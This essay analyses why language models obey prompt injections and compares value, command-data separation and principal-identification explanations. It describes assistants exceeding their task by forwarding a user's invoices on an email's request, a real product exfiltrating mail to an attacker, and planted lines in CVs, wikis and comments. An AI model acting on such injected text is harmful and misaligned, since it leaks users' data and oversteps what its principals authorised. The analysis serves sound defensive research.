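# Why language models obey injected instructions: a failure of values, of competence, or of knowing the principal

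## What an injected instruction is and three explanations of why models obey it

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model acts on them. Companies now build assistants on these models that open emails, search the web and edit files for people, and much of what the assistants read comes from strangers. A stranger who writes an instruction into a web page or email can sometimes get the assistant to follow it, even though neither the user nor the company that built it wanted that. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and the answer affects how developers should train models.

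As a running example, suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a supplier, and the email contains a request that the assistant forward the user's invoices to an outside address. A good assistant writes the summary without forwarding anything, and perhaps mentions the odd request. An assistant that obeys the injected instruction sends the invoices.

Real products have behaved this way. Willison (2026), a programmer whose weblog has followed these attacks since 2022, describes a flaw in the email product Superhuman AI that became public in January 2026. When asked to summarise recent mail, the product followed instructions in one untrusted message and sent the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's online form. Superhuman fixed the flaw. Attacks also fail, and more often than they used to. In June 2026 Willison reported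 on a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody got it to leak a secret. The assistant had written rules against acting on requests in emails. Any explanation of why models obey injected instructions also has to account for how often they don't.

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would drop a translation task and obey an instruction in the sentence it was supposed to translate. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed naming this after SQL injection, in which a program carelessly inserts a user's text into a database command and the database runs that text as part of the command. Programmers fixed that problem by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for the same fix in language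 models, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current designs.

In these early examples, the attacker typed directly into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks in which the attacker instead plants text where the model will later find it, such as on a web page or in an email. The paper calls this indirect prompt injection and demonstrates it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. The supplier's email is an example of this kind of attack.

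### One stream of text

Software cuts all the text a model receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence, so an email does not reach the model as a separate object. In the invoice case, the sequence starts with a system message, in which the company that built the assistant describes its job. The user's request comes next, followed by the model's call to the tool that opens mail, and then the tool output, which is the text of the email. The model then continues writing, based on everything before it. The application shows the user any summary the model writes, and it sends the invoices if the model writes a call to the mail tool with them attached.

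The application labels each message with a role tag (system, user, assistant or tool) to keep the sources apart. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says that a user tag marks outside text that needs a response, an assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output, and a tool tag marks material that the model should use as information but never obey. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have a further tag for that reasoning.

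Modern systems stop the supplier's email from simply forging a role tag. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that these systems separate messages with special tokens that only the application can insert. If someone types the same characters into an email, the software breaks them up into ordinary text. The role word right after the last genuine boundary is therefore always the true role, and a network of only two layers could look it up. The stream thus shows that the request came from a tool, but a model may not rely on that information. In ordinary conversations the tag, style and content of a message all point to the same source, so a model can do well in training without learning to give the tag priority over the other two.

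Roles also differ in authority. A principal is a party whose instructions the model is meant to follow, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) names three for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs" and don't have this authority. Under the constitution, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, a case close to the running example, Claude should take into account that the email contains them and look to its principals for what to do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how that company's models should behave, ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. It gives tool messages no authority unless a higher-ranked party delegates it.

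The tag still doesn't always show who wrote the text. In OpenAI's scheme, the user role also holds any data that an application wants to supply, and people paste in text they haven't read to the end. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for help turning it into an email. The last line of the article is an instruction to search the user's mail and forward anything sensitive. That line is tagged "user", although a stranger wrote it. OpenAI wants the model to help with the article and then ask whether the user really intended the instruction in the last line.

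### How a model comes to follow instructions

The first stage of building an assistant is pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to serve anyone. If the text is an email containing a request, a base model might continue it with a reply, a second email or a signature.

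In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on example conversations in which the assistant does what the user asks. These conversations include the role tags. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or automatic graders score them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. The result is called a tuned model.

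In most of this training, a model scores well by doing what the text asks, and in most of the examples the request really does come from a principal. Edelman and colleagues say early injections worked easily because developers had trained models to follow instructions but not to choose which ones to follow. Developers have since trained models against known attacks and on the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

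### Injection and jailbreaking

People often call jailbreaks "prompt injection", a usage Willison (2024) objected to in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison defines prompt injection as an attack that works by joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. The user is the victim of an indirect injection, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, who might try to argue or trick the model into giving instructions for making a drug.

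Jailbreaks and injections overlap a little. Ye and colleagues also count a user message that imitates a system prompt as an injection, since lower-ranked text is taking on the authority of a higher role. But the difference matters for explaining the failure. A jailbreaker asks for something the model should refuse to give anyone, whereas forwarding invoices is an ordinary office task that the assistant should do if the user asks. The request is wrong only because of its source. A model could therefore become very good at recognising harmful requests and still send the invoices.

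### Four steps, and where each explanation puts the fault

To handle the supplier's email correctly, the assistant has to get four things right:

1. Notice that the email contains an instruction, as distinct from material to summarise.
2. Attribute the instruction to a source, here whoever wrote the email.
3. Judge whether that source has authority over the assistant. The supplier has none.
4. Act accordingly, which means finishing the summary and leaving the invoices alone.

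A network need not work through these in order, or even separately. The list is a way of locating a fault. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, use a similar one with three stages: identify the instructions, resolve conflicts between them, and produce a response that respects the outcome. Mistakes about the source and mistakes about its rank both fall under their second stage. They also state the rule for resolving conflicts exactly. If *I* is the set of instructions in the conversation and ℓ(*i*) is the rank of the message that instruction *i* came from, the instructions still in force are

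*A* = { *i* in *I* : no *j* in *I* with ℓ(*j*) > ℓ(*i*) conflicts with *i* }.

Kariyappa and Suh count an action as a conflict when it goes outside the scope that a principal has authorised. The instructions "summarise this email" and "forward the invoices" don't contradict each other, and an assistant could follow both. Forwarding the invoices still counts as a conflict under this definition, because the user authorised only a summary.

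The separation explanation puts the fault at step one. It holds that models do not reliably distinguish text to act on from text to process. On this view, a model that forwards the invoices has understood the request in some sense, but has no firm notion of an instruction that is only there to be read. David C makes the strong version of this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C argues that databases are designed to treat commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token, so attempts to mark some text as data impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that injection may never be fully fixed and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program that has powers its caller lacks and can be tricked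 into using them on the caller's behalf.

The point about design seems right, but a network with no built-in distinction can still learn one from examples, imperfectly, and the 6,000 failed emails suggest that some models have. Whether text is an instruction or data also depends on context. Kariyappa and Suh describe an email asking when a company's next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of new mail, the email is data, but if the user has asked the assistant to respond to new mail, it contains a request to act on, which may conflict with a company rule against sharing project details. The email can't be classified on its own, so whatever skill is missing at step one has to include reading the rest of the conversation.

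The principal explanation places the fault at step two or step three. The model would obey only its principals, but it is wrong or unsure about who they are. It may misattribute the request, taking the supplier's words for the user's because of how they sound, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion. Or it may correctly identify who wrote the email but misjudge whether that person has authority. Authority can be hard to judge, even for a careful reader, because users delegate it. A user who tells the assistant to deal with whatever the supplier needs has given the supplier's email some authority. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, limits this delegated authority to the bounds of the user's task. Sending the supplier a copy of its own invoice might fall within those bounds, but sending every invoice to an unknown address would not.

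The values explanation places the failure at step four. On this account, the model recognizes that the request comes from a stranger with no authority over it, but sends the invoices anyway because training rewarded compliance so broadly that it complies with nearly anyone. The remedy would then be to change the model's dispositions, since better information about sources would make no difference. OpenAI's classification of the problem doesn't settle whether this explanation is right. Its *Model Spec* lists obeying instructions hidden in a website under "misaligned goals", but the same heading covers a model that misunderstands its task and deletes files the user wanted to keep.

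Each explanation can be true of different cases, even for the same model at different times. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a small test whose results suggest this. The experimenters placed different texts in the same records and counted how often an agent, working under their written rules, carried out the request. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 acted on plainly injected text in none of 40 runs, but in 24 of 40 when the instruction came from what the paper calls a "non-author actor", a condition meant to test authority. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna acted in 7 of 40 runs in the first condition and 24 of 40 in the second. A general inability to tell commands from data explains Sonnet 5's results poorly, and a mistake about whose instructions count explains them better. Luna may have had a further problem in the seven runs where it acted on plainly injected text.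 Ten tasks with four attempts each is thin evidence, but it is enough to raise doubt that every failure has the same cause.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers mostly measure the problem by attack success rate, the share of injection attempts in which the model follows the injected instruction. Many use AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for instance whether money was transferred.

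A low attack success rate can mislead in two ways. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were easier to attack, and pointed out that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has worked on them. A model may also decline the task for reasons unrelated to its source. To allow for this, Edelman and colleagues gave models the same AgentDojo tasks twice, once as a direct request from the user and once as injected text that imitated the user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the user asked and 29.7% when they were injected, so its low rate on the injected tasks doesn't show that it resisted the injection.

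Asking the model who wrote the request could help to tell the explanations apart. A wrong answer is good evidence that the model mistook the principal, but a right answer is weaker evidence that it didn't, since a model may be able to identify the source when asked but not use that information while acting. Kariyappa and Suh found a similar gap in Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. The system message told it to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. With one exchange between the two messages, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight exchanges it never did. Yet when they asked it directly whether the messages conflicted, it was right almost every time.

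The other is how models respond to new kinds of attack. Ye and colleagues note that a model can resist an injection because it recognises the text as tool output or because it recognises a familiar attack from training. Either could produce a good score against old attacks, but a model that relies on familiarity should obey an unfamiliar injection, while one that recognises tool output should resist however the order is worded.

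The table shows what we would expect under each explanation if other things were equal. In real models they rarely are, since a larger model has usually also been trained differently.

| Observation | Values explanation | Separation explanation | Principal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | No safer, and better able to carry out a stranger's order | Safer if the distinction is a skill that grows with size; no safer if the design rules it out | Safer when the source is plain; still open to a good disguise |
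| More helpfulness training | More obedience to everyone, strangers included | Little change, unless the examples include instructions to leave alone | More obedience to whoever the model takes for its user, and no more to a recognised stranger |
| Disguised sources | Little effect, since an open order from a stranger already works | Little effect; it matters more whether the text reads as a command | A large rise in attack success |
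| The model's answer when asked who spoke | Correct, and the model obeys anyway | No firm prediction; the model may know the source and not use it | Often wrong, or right about the person and wrong about that person's authority |
| New kinds of attack | Work if they ask for something the model has not learned to refuse | Work when they present commands in a form that training did not cover | Work if they offer a new way to pass as a principal; new wording alone adds little |

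## Conceptual arguments about values, commands and authority

### What would make it a failure of values

Whether sending the invoices shows bad values depends on what counts as a failure of values. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, has a narrow definition that suits this question. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator (whoever the AI works for, which is the user in the running example) if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction or overlook a bad side effect. Teaching it more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

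In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still trying to do what the operator wants, so it counts as aligned under his definition. An assistant taken in by a disguised email is instead wrong about which words came from its operator, and the definition doesn't cover that mistake. The assistant is aligned but misinformed if its motive is "do what my user asks", and not aligned with the user at all if its motive is "do what this text asks". Christiano comes close to this case when he remarks that it may not mean much to ask whether an assistant is aligned with an operator it can't recognise. But today's assistants recognise their users most of the time, so we still have to answer the question.

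An assistant is clearly misaligned under the definition if it knows that a stranger wrote the request, knows that the user would object, and sends the invoices anyway. Knowing that a stranger wrote the request is not enough, because strangers sometimes ask for things that the user would be glad to have done.

The fact that training rewarded compliance is weaker evidence for the values explanation than it seems, though people who favour that explanation often start from it. Christiano warns against equating an AI's motive with the objective that training optimised, and points out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness without making fitness their aim. He also admits that it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system at all.

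A workable substitute is to ask what information would change the behaviour. Suppose someone truthfully tells the assistant that the supplier, not the user, wrote the request to forward the invoices. If the assistant would then stop, it failed because it didn't know who wrote the request. If it would carry on, better information about sources won't help. The test is imperfect because a model trained on known attacks might take the remark as a hint that something is wrong and stop for that reason.

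### Two rules that fit the same training data

A second distinction, from reinforcement learning, is between goals that fail to generalise and capabilities that fail to generalise. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skill carried over to the new levels but it pursued the wrong goal. If the agent had fallen into the first pit instead, its capabilities would have failed to generalise.

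The assistant that forwards the invoices looks like the agent that runs past the coin, because it still finds the right files, attaches them and gets the address right. But these successes don't show that every capability carried over. Working out who wrote a sentence is also a capability, and it could fail while the others keep working. The assistant would then be pursuing the right goal on behalf of the wrong person, which from outside would look just like pursuing the wrong goal.

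Ordinary training data can't settle which of the two a model has learned. For a conversation *C*, let *I*(*C*) be all the instructions in it and *U*(*C*) the instructions that come from the user. Two rules that a model might learn are:

- obey any instruction in view, which means acting on *I*(*C*);
- obey my user, which means acting on *U*(*C*).

In a simple training example, the assistant does what the user asks, and the user's request is the only instruction. Then *I*(*C*) = *U*(*C*), and both rules give the same answer and score, so even a million such examples would favour neither rule. The rules give different answers only when the conversation contains someone else's instruction and a good answer does not follow it. If such conversations make up a share *ε* of the training data, and obeying the wrong instruction lowers the score by *d* points, the second rule scores *εd* points better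 on average. When *ε* is one in 10,000, training favours the second rule only very slightly.

The share was probably never zero. People ask models to translate letters and proofread notices, which often contain instructions meant for someone else. But a model could handle these with a narrow habit, such as not obeying whatever follows a request to translate, which might not extend to an email that a tool has opened. Training on known attacks raises *ε*, but the model could still learn a rule like "obey everything except text that resembles those attacks".

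A third rule, "obey whatever sounds like my user", fits the simple examples equally well, because everything that sounds like the user in them is the user. A model that has learned this rule could reasonably be described either as pursuing a wrong goal or as being bad at recognising its user. The coin agent doesn't raise this problem, because nobody would call finding the end of the level a poor way of recognising a coin. For the assistant, the information test separates the two descriptions. A model that uses voice as a clue to the speaker should stop obeying once it learns that the speaker wasn't the user, while one that simply obeys a certain voice should continue.

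All this makes it plausible that training could produce broad obedience even if no developer meant to reward obedience to strangers. We can't tell from the instruction data alone whether this happened, because when several rules score equally well, the one a network learns depends on factors such as its architecture and what it learned in pretraining.

### Whether an email is a command or data

The separation explanation assumes that there is a distinction between commands and data for the model to learn. Kariyappa and Suh's email about a model's release date shows that this distinction is not a property of the text. The table sets out their two cases:

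| | The user asks for a summary of new mail | The user asks for replies to new mail |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Don't share project details outside the company | The same |
| Email from an outside address | Asks when the next model will come out | The same |
| Instruction the email carries | None | Tell the sender the date |
| Conflict with a higher rank | None | Yes, with the system message |
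| Correct response | Tell the user that someone asked for the date | Reply without giving the date |

Kariyappa and Suh express this by giving each message *m* an instruction component ψ<sub>I</sub>(*m*, *C*) and a data component ψ<sub>D</sub>(*m*, *C*), which both depend on the conversation *C*. A filter that takes only the email as input would be a function *f*(*m*), so it would give the same email the same label in every conversation, but here the labels need to differ.

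The assistant has to decide how far the contents of the email may steer its actions, and it can only find that out by reading what the user asked for. This is true even if we say that the user's "reply" is the only instruction and that the email supplies information about what a reply would have to cover. That is a reasonable way to talk, and it keeps commands and data apart, but it doesn't make the assistant's decision any easier.

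The email has a different function in each conversation, but an outsider wrote it in both, whatever the user goes on to request. So a developer can hope to label in advance where a passage came from, but not whether it should affect what the assistant does.

This weakens the separation explanation but does not refute it. The explanation works best when the task makes clear that a text is only there to be processed. When GPT-3 followed an instruction in a sentence it was supposed to translate, it was clear that the user had authorised only the translation. But when the task is to deal with someone's mail, a model that treats the wrong sentence as a command may have misjudged what its user authorised, and the principal explanation covers that mistake.

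The example is also relevant to the comparison with SQL injection. In a parameterised query, the programmer writes a command with a gap, such as a search for a customer with the name left blank. The database fixes the command's structure before it fills in the name, so text in the gap can change which customer the search returns but can't turn the search into a deletion.

David C thinks language models can't have an equivalent because of how they work. The release-date email provides another reason, which would apply to any machine. "Summarise this email" is quite like a parameterised query, since the email should affect only the wording of the summary. "Reply to this email" is different, because the user wants the assistant's action to depend on what the sender asks. If a programmer told a database to do whatever the text in a certain field requested, parameters would give no protection,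 however well the database kept commands and data apart.

Some of this trouble arises even when the model has no reply to send. David C describes a recruitment system that scores CVs, in which one applicant has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter wants the applicant's qualifications, but not the hidden instruction, to affect the score, so the model has to distinguish between two ways the same document can influence it.

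### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy introduced David C's preferred comparison, the confused deputy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a story about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

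The values and separation explanations don't fit this story, because the compiler had no desire to please anyone and was meant to accept file names as input. Its error was to use a permission it held for one purpose to carry out a request from someone who lacked that permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that names a file and carries the permission to use it. If users have to supply such a token, they can't direct the compiler to a file they couldn't write to themselves.

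In the running example, the supplier names some files and an address, and the assistant provides the user's permission to read the files and send mail. David C passes on a remedy in Hardy's spirit from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The remedy is to lower a model's privileges to those of a party while the model processes that party's text.

The comparison fits well up to a point. Hardy's compiler had no way to judge whether its user was entitled to the file, so nobody would say it judged badly. But developers expect a language model to make such judgements, and they publish rules for making them.

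### What developers' rules say about documents

OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to KIberblick's German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new edition also has a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, but with a new classification of risks. The "misaligned goals" heading discussed earlier and the detailed rules that follow are from the October 2025 edition.

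Under those rules, the model first collects candidate instructions from the Model Spec and the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages, then discards those that don't apply. By default, OpenAI treats attached files and quoted passages like tool outputs, as information with no authority. This is stricter than ranking tool outputs last, as Kariyappa and Suh do. Suppose the supplier asks in the email for the summary to be in French. If the email had the lowest rank, the model might follow the request, because no higher-ranked instruction mentions language. Under OpenAI's default rule, the model wouldn't count the request as an instruction at all.

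Anthropic's constitution reaches much the same result for documents, but relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation thoroughly enough to work out, in most cases, any rules the company might write. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so its account of principals may not hold for every Claude model.

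Neither company could adopt the rule "never act on instructions in a document", because users often want the assistant to follow such instructions. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a new feature expects it to follow the project's README without being told to. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 edition clarified that relevant tool outputs may carry implicit authority when following them fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects.

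OpenAI then asks the model to use its judgement, ignoring instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task and following those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction may be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask. In the remaining cases it should make its best guess and say so prominently. It should also consider how much the user is likely to know about and control the file. An instruction file in the project's own directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

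Delegation can also be partial. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer tells the assistant to follow the customer's saved preferences on style but ignore any that affect substance. The preferences include a thank-you at the end of each message and whatever shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should say thank you and refuse the discount. When a principal gives a document authority over some actions, the assistant should carry out only the requests in the document that fall within that authority.

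Users rarely spell out *D*, so an assistant told to "do what the supplier's email asks" has to estimate it. If the estimate is wrong, the assistant has misjudged the supplier's authority, even if it knows who wrote the email and which sentences are requests.

Another of OpenAI's examples is harder to explain as a failure to know the principal. A user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give administrator rights to outside accounts. The assistant should stop and ask. It has the right page, and the user did delegate authority to that page, so only the content reveals the attack. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the 2026 edition have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The wiki example, though older, has the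 same weakness, because a request to switch off two-factor authentication is obviously alarming. A small, ordinary alteration would give the assistant very little evidence of an attack.

### When the message comes from another AI agent

Assistants increasingly pass work to other assistants, and they then have to pass on the authority behind it too. The published rules are fairly clear about the results that come back. OpenAI gives no authority to messages written by an assistant, including the model's own earlier ones. Anthropic classes tool results as conversational inputs, which would include a report that another agent returns through a tool.

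Delegated work is harder to protect. OpenAI requires that the agents an assistant delegates to, and any agents further down the chain, stay within the scope the user agreed to and respect later changes to it, including requests to stop. Suppose one assistant reads the supplier's email, is fooled by it, and tells a second assistant to send the invoices. This request appears where the second assistant normally finds its user's instructions. The second assistant sends the invoices, even though it has read the role tag correctly and followed the party it is supposed to follow.

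Better values or a better grasp of roles would not have led the second assistant to prevent this, since it did nothing wrong by either standard. The scope rule could have prevented it, but only if the second assistant had learned the task's limits from the user's original request. If the first assistant supplied those limits, they may already have included sending the invoices.

### A false reason and no disguise

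The hardest case for all three explanations involves no impersonation and no orders. Suppose the supplier's email falsely claims that the user will lose money unless copies of the invoices reach a certain address that day. The assistant believes the claim and sends the copies to prevent the loss.

The assistant is aligned by Christiano's definition, since it was trying to do what the user wants. It also correctly read the email as information, and it knew that the supplier wrote the email and had no authority over the assistant. It acted on what it took to be the user's interests, but it was wrong about the facts.

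Security specialists use the term "social engineering" for deceiving people who have legitimate access into misusing it. Prompt injection can be viewed the same way, with the assistant as an employee whom a plausible stranger can deceive. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec leans toward this view. It compares the assistant to a "conscientious employee" and describes a model that follows instructions hidden in a website as "being misled by a third party". If this view is right, injection will probably persist as long as fraud does, and developers should expect to make it rarer and less damaging but not to eliminate it.

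Someone who thinks models obey injected instructions because they misidentify the principal can reply that this lumps together two faults. An employee who pays a false invoice because the letter seemed to come from the managing director is wrong about the source. An employee who pays because a stranger told a sad story is right about the source but gullible. Correctly labelling every word by its author would fix only the first fault.

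The reply seems correct, and it exposes a gap in the rule that documents carry no authority. Philosophers distinguish practical authority, the standing to tell someone what to do, from theoretical authority, the standing to tell them what is true. A web page can lack practical authority, but it must have some theoretical authority, or searching the web would be pointless. OpenAI tells its models not to let orders, moral appeals or logical arguments in lower-ranked text change how they interpret higher-ranked instructions. The supplier's false claim changes the assistant's beliefs, not its interpretation of the user's instructions, and the same instructions then seem to call for a different action.

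Some of OpenAI's examples are hard to classify as either obeying a command or believing a claim. In one, a user who has given a social security number asks about a tax credit, and the assistant finds a page recommending a quick check through a link that would contain the number. OpenAI labels using the link as blindly following embedded instructions, but it could equally be described as believing bad advice. In another, a spam comment tells any language model reading it that the comment is relevant and isn't spam. OpenAI also classes this as malicious instructions, although the comment contains a false statement and no command. A model that had learned to disregard only commands would have no defence against either example.

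Gullibility, a possible fourth explanation, isn't enough to explain the failure in the invoice case. The user asked for a summary, and the supplier's claim wouldn't have widened that request even if it were true. A careful human assistant who believed the claim would tell the user about the deadline and leave the invoices where they were. OpenAI's rule on scope also forbids sending them, because it bars an assistant from going beyond the agreed task even when that seems best for the user. So an assistant that sends the invoices has made two mistakes. It believed the supplier, and it treated a belief about the user's interests as permission to act.

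When the user's request is broader, gullibility alone can cause the harm. If the user has said "keep my account with this supplier in good order", sending documents to meet a deadline may well be part of the job, but only if the deadline is real. Requests like this are common in agent work. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model in such settings should fill in details that its instructions leave open, and a false reason can influence those details. Asking models to look past the literal instruction to the intention behind it, as the 2026 edition does, probably makes crude injections easier to reject, since someone who asks for a summary doesn't want invoices forwarded. But it may also make models easier for a persuasive stranger to mislead.

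Checking with the user would often be enough. Christiano says an aligned AI would decide whether to ask by considering how much the decision matters to its operator, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. In the simplest version, the assistant should ask whenever *pL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the supplier's claim is false, *L* is the user's loss if the invoices go to a fraudster and *c* is the inconvenience of asking, valued in pounds. This ignores any harm from delay. If *p* is 2% and *L* is £5,000, the expected loss is £100, which far outweighs the inconvenience of answering a question. An assistant that doesn't ask may have been too trusting and set *p* too low. It may also have estimated everything correctly but given too little weight to the user's loss, which would be a fault in its values.

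The information test from earlier can distinguish some of these assistants. A gullible assistant already knows that the supplier wrote the email, so telling it this changes nothing, but it should stop when told that the deadline is invented. An assistant that mistook the supplier's words for the user's should stop when it learns who wrote them. One that knowingly obeys strangers would still send the invoices after learning both facts.

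## Comparisons across model size and stage of training

If the values explanation is right, helpfulness training, or anything else that makes a model better at following instructions, should also make it more obedient to strangers. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper about agents that leak data after opening a web address, argues that a perfect instruction follower "would carry out injected instructions exactly as written". Its experiments did not test this claim, since they used only one small model. The claim also depends on whose instructions the model follows, because a model that perfectly followed its user's request for a summary would leave the invoices alone.

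Developers rarely release versions of a model that differ only in the amount of helpfulness training. Researchers instead compare a base model with the tuned model made from it, or compare models of different sizes, because larger models usually follow instructions better. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, so a 7B model has seven billion.

### Stray remarks in ordinary documents

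*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence for the prediction. Its benchmark, DistractionIF, has no attacker. Each test gives the model an office text, such as an email thread or an annotated draft, and a task, such as translating the text or extracting names from it. The text contains three instruction-like remarks, drawn at random from a pool of more than 40. They might ask for another language, a particular output format or a word limit, and they read like side comments or leftovers from a web page. To pass, the model must do the task, ignore all three remarks and get the format right.

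Scores in Alibaba's Qwen3 family fell as the models got larger. With written reasoning switched off, the 0.6B model passed 65.97% of the tests and the 235B model passed 37.6%. The decline appeared whether the task and text came in one user message, in separate messages, or with the task in the system message. Incompetence alone can't explain the small model's higher score, because a model that botches the translation also fails the test.

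Reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with up to about 32B parameters that use the whole network for every token. Su and colleagues suggest that it drew more attention to the remarks. But reasoning raised the scores of the family's three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The largest Qwen3 models are all mixture-of-experts models, so Su and colleagues can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of size. Still, reasoning should help little if a model correctly identifies a remark as someone else's and obeys it anyway. The improvement fits better with a mistake that some models can correct by reasoning.

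DistractionIF also may not measure obedience to strangers. The remarks always appear in a user message, and someone who pastes in a draft with a marginal note about its length may want the model to act on the note. Su and colleagues describe the larger models as over-interpreting the text by picking out a "true body" and treating the remarks as directions for handling it. That sounds like an error about what the user authorised (the principal explanation) or about which sentences are instructions (the separation explanation). Su and colleagues attribute the failure to helpfulness in their title, but their main comparison varied model size.

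Su and colleagues also looked for a cause in the probabilities that the models assign to text. They used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a passage. For a passage *X* of *N* tokens,

PPL(*X*) = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>) ).

The perplexity of answers that followed the remarks was 2.24 times that of correct answers for the 0.6B model, and 1.30 times for the 32B model. A high ratio means that the distracted answer is much less probable per token under the model than the correct one. The lower ratio for the 32B model suggests that this difference is smaller in larger models.

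Qwen3-235B wrote the distracted answers and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones, for 131 texts chosen because Qwen3-235B had failed on them completely. The distracted answers may be predictable to a larger Qwen model partly because another Qwen model wrote them. Even for the 32B model, the correct answers were more predictable on average.

Su and colleagues' training experiment gives more evidence about values. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 2,000 new examples, all of which put the task and the text in the same message. For each example the model wrote a group of answers, and training favoured the ones that met more of the marking criteria than the group's average. The pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when task and text shared a message, from 63.4% to 66.3% when they came separately, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task was in the system message. Scores on IFEval,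 a general test of instruction following, rose slightly from 82.07 to 82.99.

Training the model to ignore stray remarks did not make it less helpful on this test, which suggests that helpfulness does not depend on obeying them. In the training examples, "obey any instruction in view" and "obey my user" lead to different answers, and a few thousand examples were enough to shift the model towards the second rule. However, the same process generated the training and test examples, so the model may have learned little more than to ignore remarks of this sort.

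### Larger models as targets of attack

When someone plants the instructions deliberately, larger models are often easier to attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a method of training models against injection, but an appendix compares three of Meta's Llama models without that training. From least to most able to follow instructions, they are Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison.

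The two 70B models are the same size, so size can't explain why the newer one was more vulnerable. The result therefore supports the values explanation better than a comparison of large and small models would. But we don't know what Meta changed between the two versions. Chen and colleagues call the comparison a proxy study because it assumes that Meta trained all three models in similar ways.

The relationship with model size is less consistent for attacks on search rankings. In these systems, a model decides which documents best answer a query, and an attacker plants text in a document to move it up the list. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that attack success mostly rose with size, fairly steadily in Google's Gemma 3 family but irregularly in Qwen3. In one setting, attacks on the 0.6B Qwen3 model succeeded 99.9% of the time, more often than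 on any larger Qwen3 model. The same model ignored stray remarks very well in DistractionIF, and a single tendency to obey that grows with size doesn't easily explain both results.

### Whether the model can do what the attacker asks

An attack can also fail because an obedient model can't carry out the order, as Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out about weak models. If *t* is the share of attempts in which the model tries to obey and *k* is the share of those tries that succeed, then

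attack success rate = *t* × *k*.

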